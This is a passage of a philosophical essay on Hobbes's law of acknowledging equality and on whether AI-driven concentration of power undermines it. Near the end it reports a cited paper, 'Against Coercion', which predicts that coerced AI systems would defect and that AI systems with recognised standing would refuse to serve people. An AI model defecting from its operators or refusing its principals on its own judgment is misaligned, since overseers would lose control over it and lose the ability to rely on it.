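Bejan answers more generally that acknowledging equality is mostly a matter of how people behave towards one another. She starts from Hobbes's distinction between hatred, which at least treats a person as powerful enough to matter, and contempt, which treats him as "Vile and Inconsiderable". The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron had assumed that Hobbes opposed insults only because they start fights. Bejan argues that Hobbes also saw how insults lower people's rank and how everyday signs of respect can make them equals, so professing natural equality is necessary but not enough.

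Her best illustration is the picture at the front of *Leviathan*, which she discusses in *Hobbes and Hats* (2023). Small people make up the body of a crowned giant. They have their backs to the reader and look up at his face, and nearly all the men have their hats on. In seventeenth-century England, a man took off his hat to his superiors, and refusing was a well-known form of protest. Clarendon complained that the equality with which Hobbes flattered the people meant only "keeping on their hats".

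It is odd that Hobbes, of all people, let subjects keep their hats on in front of their sovereign in the frontispiece of *Leviathan*. Bejan explains that in his theory the sovereign represents the people, so the crowd would be taking off their hats to themselves. They also keep their hats on because equals don't owe one another this sign of respect. A few bareheaded men, one of them apparently a priest, kneel at the giant's elbow, and Bejan takes them to be the sovereign's ministers.

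The hats may have been the idea of the artist, Abraham Bosse, rather than Hobbes. But Bosse lived near Hobbes in Paris, and in his earlier pictures of royalty he had taken care to show inferiors bareheaded. He also drew the figures without hats in the manuscript copy that Hobbes gave to the future Charles II. Bejan concludes that Hobbes was probably responsible for the hats. Even so, we can't infer from the picture whether Hobbes thought people really were equal, since men who were equal in fact would keep their hats on too.

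A gesture can have a clear meaning whatever the person making it thinks, which helps with the problem of sincerity. Bejan describes an oatmeal-maker who appeared before a church court in 1630 and refused to take off his hat to the bishops. When one of them pressed him, he took it off to them as privy counsellors, then put it back on because as bishops they were "rags of the beast". His opinion of them had not changed between the two gestures, and everyone in the room understood both.

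A commoner mainly needs to know how the lord will treat him. He can have good reason to expect decent treatment even from a lord who despises him, if the sovereign would punish anything else. Bejan thinks that "studied hypocrisy" of this kind may in time come close to sincerity. Pretence is a much bigger problem while people are still trying to make peace, because nobody can yet punish the lord. If he privately despises the commoner, he may stop pretending as soon as it suits him.

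Bejan also expects equal respect to remain fragile after peace is made, because people who believe they have a right to it will look for slights. They have even more reason to look if they know that others may be pretending. The philosopher Philip Pettit objects that Hobbes assumes people can be satisfied only with being superior, when many would settle for equal standing. Bejan largely grants this in her later article, saying that most men are content not to be first as long as they are not last. But she adds that men have historically avoided being last by insisting that women are inferior. If that is right, some people may accept equality with one group only because they can look down on another.

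People may also become more equal because others treat them as equals. According to *The constitution of power through recognition* (2025), Hobbes half suggests in *De Cive*, then quickly drops, the idea that even God's power might consist partly in people's recognition of it. The article concerns God and sovereigns, but something similar could happen among neighbours. If Gamma's neighbours treat her as Alpha's equal, they will be more willing to ally with her, which will make her harder for Alpha to attack.

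### How much fact the later readings keep

Frilli treats equality as a fact, a norm and a matter of psychology all at once, and rejects the view that it is merely a "peace claim". He argues that people have to recognise one another as equals before there can be moral law or covenants. Everyone claims to be able to rule himself, and Frilli thinks this claim leads to the equal worth of individuals as persons.

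An advantage of this reading is that Hobbes can mean what he says in both chapter 13 and chapter 15. It also suggests a reason to grant equality that doesn't depend on fear. If I want a binding promise from you, I have to treat you as someone who can bind himself. Even a conqueror does this when he accepts a captive's promise of obedience. But this reason applies only to people who want promises from others, and the conqueror's example suggests that it allows very unequal terms.

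The step from ruling oneself to equal worth is also doubtful. As Izukura points out, Hobbes says in chapter 10 of *Leviathan* that a man's worth is his price, meaning what others would give for the use of his power. A good general, for example, is worth much more in war than in peace. On this definition, people's worth is almost never equal. Frilli could answer that people have another kind of worth that doesn't vary with demand, and Hobbes does write of acknowledging equal worth in *The Elements of Law*. But this equal worth may be something people grant one another, as Hoekstra thinks.

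Frilli himself sees a problem for Hobbes's politics, since subjects who regard themselves as equal in worth and able to rule themselves may wonder why they should let a sovereign judge for them.

Izukura moves further from the factual reading than Frilli does, and denies that Hobbes was describing a natural fact when he said that nature made people equal. Nature provides no standard for deciding which differences are too small to matter. Hobbes wants people to admit that they are equally weak, which they don't notice in ordinary life because most of what he calls a person's power is other people's help. In a war of everyone against everyone that help is gone, and people who used to compare themselves with their neighbours find that they are all easy to kill. By imagining this war, readers can see that they need peace and must accept one another as equals to get it.

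This is a good explanation of why Hobbes asks readers to imagine such a war. But it overstates how isolated people are in the state of nature, since Hobbes expects the weak to find allies there. The lack of a natural standard also doesn't rule out equal vulnerability being a fact. There is no natural standard for tallness either, but whether someone can reach a particular shelf is a matter of fact. Similarly, whether anyone is strong enough to be safe from everyone else is a factual question.

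Izukura's reading still depends on some facts. Izukura holds that the fragility of the human body is necessary, though not sufficient, to make people aware of their equality, and says that Hobbes's scheme would secure peace "as long as human conditions do not change radically".

J. Matthew Hoye, in *Sovereignty as a Vocation in Hobbes's Leviathan* (2023), presents some facts that count against equality. He argues that Hobbes thought certain people were much better suited than others to found a state. His main evidence is chapter 12 of *Leviathan*, on how religions begin and why they fail, where Hobbes says that people follow a founder because they believe he is wise, sincere and loving, and has had a revelation from God. In the chapter "New Foundations in Leviathan", Hoye stresses that these differences matter before any sovereign exists, so civil law cannot have created them.

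Hoye also rereads the passage in chapter 13 that people usually quote as proof of equality. In it, Hobbes sets aside science and the arts of language before he says that minds are equal. Hoye takes this as an exception for a rare person with a gift for both. On this reading, Hobbes's remark that everyone is content with his own wisdom shows only that vain people are equally vain.

Hoye says he may not disagree with Hoekstra in the end, since both think Hobbes asserted equality for political reasons. But Hoye's account of the founder is a problem for the third step of the argument set out earlier, because if people willingly follow someone they believe to be better than themselves, they don't always insist on equality. The normative reading is compatible with this as long as the founder doesn't demand submission as his natural due, and Hoye says the founder Hobbes describes shows no trace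 of arrogance.

It is also unclear how much real inequality chapter 12 requires. Meghan Robison objected that what matters to Hobbes is whether people believe in the founder's character. Hoye agrees in his reply, *On J. Matthew Hoye*, but says that their belief depends on how the founder actually behaves. That is reasonable, though it means that a founder who convincingly faked that character might do nearly as well. Even a gifted founder is vulnerable if he fails when people stop believing in him.

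### The facts the normative reading still needs

The replies to these objections rely on two facts about people:

- **Common vulnerability.** Nobody is strong enough, or well enough protected, to be safe from everyone else.
- **Refusal.** Enough people would rather fight than let others treat them as inferiors.

The strong have a reason to grant equality only if both of these hold.

The evidence for common vulnerability is very good. The assassins Berlin mentioned killed even kings, and everyone has to eat and sleep. Peleau and Tyrrell found people who were too weak to kill anyone, or unlikely to win a fight, but neither named anyone whom others could not kill.

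However, the normative reading requires a danger large enough to affect how strong people behave, and some of it must come from the people they are inclined to despise. The evidence for this is weaker. A king may have more to fear from his brother than from any peasant, and plenty of lords and slave-owners lived out their lives among people they treated with contempt.

The evidence about refusal is mixed. In his chapter in Lloyd's *Hobbes Today* (2013), Hoekstra calls the resistance of people who "rejected their treatment as born inferiors" a powerful force in history, and says the standard works of political thought reflect it poorly. Bejan gives several English examples. According to one chronicler, the leader of the Peasants' Revolt of 1381 was struck down while refusing to take off his hat. Lilburne refused to kneel or take off his hat before the House of Lords, and the early Quakers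 kept theirs on despite being attacked for it.

These people took serious risks rather than accept a lower place. But keeping one's hat on was a protest only because nearly everyone else took theirs off. Most servants, wives and peasants seem to have put up with low status most of the time, though they may have resented it or been afraid. So it is not true that people in general refuse to be treated as inferiors. It is much easier to defend the claim that some people will refuse in almost any society, and that those above them can't be sure who or when.

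Hobbes's premise concerns only people who "think themselves equall". How many people think so depends partly on what others have taught them. Hobbes wanted subjects to learn that they were equal by nature, and if they did, more of them would refuse to accept anything less than equality.

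## Whether inequality of power produced by AI defeats the argument

### Risse on enhanced people

People's refusal to accept a low place gives the strong a reason to grant equality only while that refusal can hurt the strong, and AI might make it harmless to them. In his conference paper *Dangerous Science*, Mathias Risse (2020) asks whether population genetics or AI could undermine philosophical ideas about equality. He starts from the normative reading of Hobbes.

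Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, thinks equality has support beyond Hobbes's argument. When people call one another equal, he says, they usually mean that all human beings deserve a certain respect, or that all citizens have a claim to equal treatment because they live under the same coercive rules. Someone may object that people differ in intelligence, strength and much else. One reply is that being human is like standing inside a circle, where some people are nearer the middle but everyone is equally inside. If people still insist that the differences matter more, Risse takes Hobbes to reply that acting on that view will start conflicts that nobody can end.

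The last two sections of the paper are about general AI, by which Risse means machine intelligence that comes close to human performance across a wide range of tasks. In 2020 he thought it was technically a long way off, though he allowed that a few breakthroughs could bring it quickly. Later progress has made his estimate out of date. He considers whether such machines might have minds and moral status, and argues that even if they did, human beings would still be morally equal to one another.

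Risse thinks the danger comes from people who want to keep up with the machines. They might alter their genes, take new drugs or connect devices to their brains, and he expects that most other people could not get these improvements. The differences between people could then become so great that Hobbes's arguments for mutual recognition would no longer hold. All the horrors Hobbes wanted to hold back would return, and human life might divide into two forms. Risse thinks the only way to prevent this may be to make the technology very widely available.

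Risse does not say which of Hobbes's conditions would fail. On the normative reading, enhancement could undermine both common vulnerability and people's refusal of unequal terms. But on Hobbes's account, an overwhelming and obvious difference in power usually ends in dominion, so the result might not be the war of all against all that Risse seems to have in mind. The enhanced would rule everyone else, and the war would be among the enhanced, who would still be dangerous to one another.

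The remedy could also make people less safe. If everyone had the same enhancements, and these made it easier to kill, people would be more equal but would need a sovereign more than ever.

### What AI has changed and what it might change

Risse's enhanced people have better bodies and minds. A person can also gain power from AI without being enhanced, by controlling machines that do what other people used to do for him. More recent work is mostly about this kind of power, which Hobbes would call instrumental.

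*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, looks at how states rely on their citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and run the legal system. Most earlier technology made people better at these roles, whereas AI could replace people in all of them. A state that no longer needed its citizens would have less reason to educate them or listen to them.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to states that live off oil, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people there live in abject poverty because the government has no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent much of their oil income on jobs, subsidies and services for their citizens. A ruler who doesn't need his citizens' taxes still relies on human soldiers, and he may still spend money on his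 citizens, perhaps because he is afraid of what they would do otherwise.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a more extreme outcome, which he calls a tail risk. In it, a country's production and military power no longer depend on the size of its population. The rich and powerful then have no reason to keep up public education or to support a basic income for people who lose their jobs. They might cut ties with everyone else and retreat into "isolated palace households".

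Carvalho also says that the advanced economies built their welfare states to stave off socialist revolutions. If he is right, this is a large-scale example of what the normative reading predicts, since the strong gave better terms to people who might otherwise have fought. Sympathy and the need for healthy workers surely contributed too. But if fear of revolution was an important motive, removing the danger would put those terms at risk.

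One of Carvalho's own footnotes gives a case in which new technology made power more equal. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, he writes, the samurai were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. The rifle had made a lifetime of sword training almost worthless and turned ordinary men into a serious threat. AI could have a similar effect if many people could get and use it. Carvalho expects power to become concentrated if the best systems continue to require a great deal of capital and secret knowledge, but he thinks elites could stop needing other people even without those requirements.

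Most of this is forecast, and what has happened so far is more modest. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) reports that governments use AI in decisions about welfare, policing and employment, and that people often have no way to understand or challenge the results. Some immigration systems have turned applicants away based on risk models that nobody explained to them. Militaries already use automated weapons. These uses give rulers more power over individuals, but no government yet has an army or an economy that can run without people.

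Chung and Schiff say that for Hobbes a sovereign's legitimacy comes from his effective capacity to command. They quote his remark that subjects' obligation lasts only as long as the sovereign's power. On that account, an AI system that made a ruler stronger would also strengthen his claim to obedience. But Hobbes goes on to specify the power "by which he is able to protect them". A ruler might have immense power and protect no one with it, so we also need to know what reasons he has to protect his subjects.

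The possibility that AI could make a sovereign much stronger than his subjects also doesn't count against Hobbes, because he thought peace required such a sovereign. But Hobbes's sovereign is strong because other people lend him their strength. AI becomes a problem for Hobbes if it lets someone be that strong without other people's help, and the less help he needs, the more serious the problem is.

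### A ruler with surveillance and human guards

Suppose a ruler uses AI to read every message and recognise every face, but relies on human soldiers and police. Hobbes thought a man would be beyond resistance only if his subjects could neither hide their malice from him nor overpower him. Surveillance might meet the first condition, but the ruler fails the second because his soldiers and police could overpower him.

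In *Behemoth*, his history of the civil wars, Hobbes considers the suggestion that an army can make people obey the law, and asks, "But what shall force the army?" Surveillance only partly solves this problem. The ruler can use it to watch his guards too, but somebody still has to arrest the disloyal ones. If enough of them are disloyal, the ruler will be unable to stop their plot even though he knows about it.

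Even a very good system could leave him in danger. If he faced one plot a month, and the system stopped 99 in 100 while the rest succeeded, his chance of surviving ten years would be about 3 in 10. In practice, such a system would deter most people from plotting, so he would face fewer attempts, but he would still have reason to worry about them.

His subjects need a commonwealth as much as before, since without one they could easily kill one another. Surveillance may make the commonwealth better at protecting them from one another, as Hobbes intended, because people who know that the police will catch a murderer have less reason to fear their neighbours.

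The ruler has an obvious reason to treat his guards well and a less direct one to treat everyone else well. He needs their taxes, and the guards have parents and friends among them. But he could recruit his guards from one region or sect, pay them generously and encourage them to despise the rest of the population, as rulers have often done. His vulnerability gives him a reason to offer good terms to the people he depends on, who may be a small minority.

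Subjects still have to treat one another as equals, because resentment among them could lead to violence and spread to the guards. Surveillance would also make it much easier to enforce Hobbes's law against contempt. That law covers even facial expressions, which no seventeenth-century government could have policed.

### Automated force and uncertain rivals

Suppose several rulers have machines that fight without human soldiers, and none of them knows how strong the others are. They no longer have to fear a mutiny, but each might lose a war.

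According to Hoekstra, Hobbes usually explains war more by people's uncertainty or mistakes about their relative strength than by their actual equality. But uncertainty, like equality, can also give both sides a reason to want peace. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the two farmers, that winning a war is worth 100, peace 60 and death 0. A ruler who knew he had a 90 per cent chance of winning would fight. If he thought it equally likely that his chance was 90 per cent or 20 per cent, fighting would be worth only 55, and he would prefer peace. His rival's chance would then be 10 or 80 per cent, making fighting worth 45, so the rival would prefer peace as well.

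That works only if both judge the odds realistically. If each believes his own machines are better and puts his chance of winning at 80 per cent, both will want to fight. Hobbes thought most people overrate themselves. In *On Silviya Lechner*, a reply to critics of her book *Hobbesian Internationalism*, Lechner adds that knowing what means people have is not enough, because their goals differ and change. A ruler could count every machine his rival owned and still not know whether the rival meant to attack.

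The rivals therefore have good reason to seek peace and offer one another equal terms. It is less clear whether they need a common sovereign. Hobbes thought that states could live with a permanent danger of war because their subjects could still farm and trade. But if automated weapons could destroy a government overnight, rulers would be more like individuals who have to sleep among their enemies, and would have a stronger reason to accept a power over them all.

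Ordinary people benefit from this only indirectly. In this case production still needs workers, so a ruler who treats his subjects badly may lose their labour or find them helping a rival. That gives them some bargaining power, but they would lose much of it if the rivals agreed to return defectors, and more if one ruler won. For now, subjects still have to treat one another as equals, and each ruler has a reason to insist on it, because quarrels among his subjects would weaken him in war.

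All this assumes that the machines obey. *Against Coercion* (2026), which argues for bringing AI systems into the social contract, predicts that a regime built on coerced AI would need more and more control to keep the AI from defecting. It also predicts that AI systems with recognised standing would refuse to serve people acting in bad faith. If so, the ruler would depend on the machines' cooperation, as rulers before depended on that of their guards.

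But he would then have to offer terms to the machines, and his subjects would gain only if the machines wanted them to. *Against Coercion* expects the machines to want this because they would need human society to maintain power grids and supply chains. This reason holds only as long as the machines can't do that work themselves.

### A lead that everyone can see

Finally, suppose one man controls machines that fight, farm, build and repair one another, and everyone can see that no combination of people could defeat him.

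A man who merely owns machines still has a human body. *Artificial Persons* (2026) traces people's rough equality of power to the facts that they are vulnerable, they die, and they can't be in two places at once. The paper casts doubt on whether these facts hold for artificial persons, but they do hold for the owner. He is safe only if his machines can protect him from everyone who comes near him, including his doctor and his children.

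Suppose that they can. Everyone else still needs a commonwealth, because they are in danger from one another, but they may be unable to form one. Compared with this man, they are like a family that Hobbes thinks is too weak to count as a commonwealth. They could appoint judges and keep their promises to one another while he left them alone, but they could not defend these arrangements against him.

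They could also submit to him, as Hobbes's defeated soldier submits to the victor. But the victor wants the soldier's labour and has to live with him, whereas the man with the machines doesn't need anyone's labour and is safe even when he sleeps. He might accept people's promises because he enjoys being obeyed, or because he cares what happens to them, but his own security gives him no reason to. If he accepts no promise, then according to *Leviathan* they have no duty to obey him and he has not founded a commonwealth. So an inequality this great threatens Hobbes's account of conquest as well as his account of agreement.

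Izukura argues that people are vulnerable and desire recognition because they can't survive without one another's help. The man with the machines no longer needs that help, but he may still desire recognition, which requires other people to exist. His desire is unlikely to win them equal terms, because Hobbes's proud men want others to honour them as superiors and seem happy to accept honour from people they look down on.

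If one person controls AI machines that no one else can resist, whether the others must still treat one another as equals depends on what he does. If he ignores them, they have to keep the peace themselves, and they need the ninth law as much as anyone Hobbes had in mind. If his machines stop every act of violence before it happens, people can insult one another without starting a war, and Hobbes's reason for the law, the need for peace, no longer applies. Yet they would be more nearly equal in fact than ever before, because the strongest and the weakest would be equally helpless against him.

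### The verdict on each reading

| Case | Factual reading | Stipulative reading | Normative reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surveillance with human guards | Ruler and subjects are not equally vulnerable, but all are vulnerable | Describes what would follow if the guards deserted | The ruler has reason to grant good terms, mainly to those he depends on; subjects must treat one another as equals |
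| Automated force, uncertain rivals | The rivals are vulnerable to one another, but hardly to ordinary people | Fits the rivals, who have no ruler over them | The rivals must treat one another as equals, and so must their subjects; the subjects get good terms from a ruler while he needs them |
| Automated force and production, visible lead | Even common vulnerability is false of the leader, though true of everyone else | Fits only the people he leaves alone | The leader has no reason to grant equality; the others do if they have to keep their own peace |

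A defender of the factual reading might rightly answer that Hobbes's premise remains true even in the third case, since it concerns only faculties of body and mind, and a man with a million drones may be no stronger or cleverer than his neighbours. But Hobbes needs the premise to show that nobody can feel secure, and it can't show that here because the drones allow their owner to feel secure.

On the stipulative reading, people ruled by the man in the third case can still have a reason to obey him if he protects them, because they may well be worse off with no ruler at all. But the same reason would apply to almost any ruler who keeps order, and it does not give him a reason to treat them well.

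### Overwhelming, widespread and manifest

Hoekstra's condition that no natural inequality be overwhelming, widespread and manifest extends to machines, as it does to walls and loyal guards. A person's advantage over others is overwhelming only if he can do without them, so its size can be misleading. The ruler in the first case may be a thousand times more powerful than any of his subjects and still depend on a few hundred guards. He would get closer to an overwhelming advantage by no longer needing those guards than by doubling his army. In the second case, each ruler may have an overwhelming advantage over ordinary people in battle, but he still needs their work, and he has no such advantage over his rivals.

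An inequality is widespread when it puts many people at a disadvantage, so one produced by AI can become less widespread as more people get the technology. If AI spread as rifles did in Japan, it could defeat Hobbes's argument at first and later restore the premise of equal vulnerability. But the first owner might use his lead to stop it from spreading.

When an inequality of power is not obvious, the weak may go on refusing unequal terms, but they can also make the opposite mistake and submit to someone who only appears unbeatable. Hobbes says a reputation for power is itself power. A ruler whose surveillance missed half of what people did might therefore be nearly as safe as one whose surveillance missed nothing, provided everyone believed it caught everything.

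AI can create such false impressions about people as well as about armies. In the volume that contains Risse's paper, the theologian Christoph Markschies describes German software that scores applicants on how their speech comes across, for example as authoritarian. The scores look scientific, but they are based on ratings by laypeople the company found through an online platform for casual work. Markschies concludes that the software seems to give better evidence of inequality than it does. If people came to trust such scores, some might stop thinking of themselves as equal to others, even though they had become no weaker. Hobbes's ninth law would then lose its main premise, which is about what people think of themselves.

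### Whether the normative reading survives

If AI makes people very unequal in power, Hobbes's argument, as Hoekstra reads it, might no longer give some people a reason to grant equality. That would not make Hoekstra wrong about what Hobbes meant in 1651.

In its favour, the second branch of the ninth law already allows for natural inequality, and inequality from another source should make no difference as long as the strong still need peace with the weak. Everyone who now has power from AI depends on other people to build the machines, supply their electricity and guard their buildings. The third case is an exception that Hobbes allowed for when he discussed irresistible power.

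The exception may also be less secure than it looks, because the man with the machines will die. His heirs may then be rivals of uncertain strength who need agreement as much as anyone else. If he cares about them, he has some reason to leave institutions that people will accept. But that reason depends on affection, which Hobbes did not want his argument to rely on, and it protects mainly the people whom the heirs would need.

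One objection to the normative reading is that it fails the people who most need it, those too weak to make trouble. Refusing unequal terms does not help them if nobody needs their agreement, just as a strike does not help workers whose employer has already replaced them.

The process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* adds a problem that Hobbes's argument handles poorly. He expected people to fight when others showed contempt for them. But a government could slowly stop needing its citizens without insulting anybody. Officials might go on calling everyone equal, and mean it, while schools and hospitals got a little worse each year. People might never feel that someone had treated them as inferiors, or might feel it only once they had nothing left to bargain with. Hobbes could object that the ninth law requires equal benefits as well as polite words. The officials would be breaking that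 law, but his argument would no longer give them a strong reason to keep it.

The objection defeats the argument in the third case, if that case ever arises. It is much weaker in the first two, where rulers still depend on guards, workers or allies, as all rulers do today. So for now the argument still gives the powerful a reason to grant equality, though they have the most reason to grant it to the people they need most.

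This suggests that people should settle the terms while they can still refuse. The token-tax paper, for example, proposes that governments tax the use of AI before they lose all incentive to care for their citizens. Hobbes similarly advises a victor to demand security from his captive while he has the upper hand, but the victor can enforce the promise afterwards. Hobbes thought that covenants without the sword were only words, and that a sovereign makes no covenant with his subjects in any case. A tax law passed today would protect people later only if someone the government still needed was willing to insist on it.
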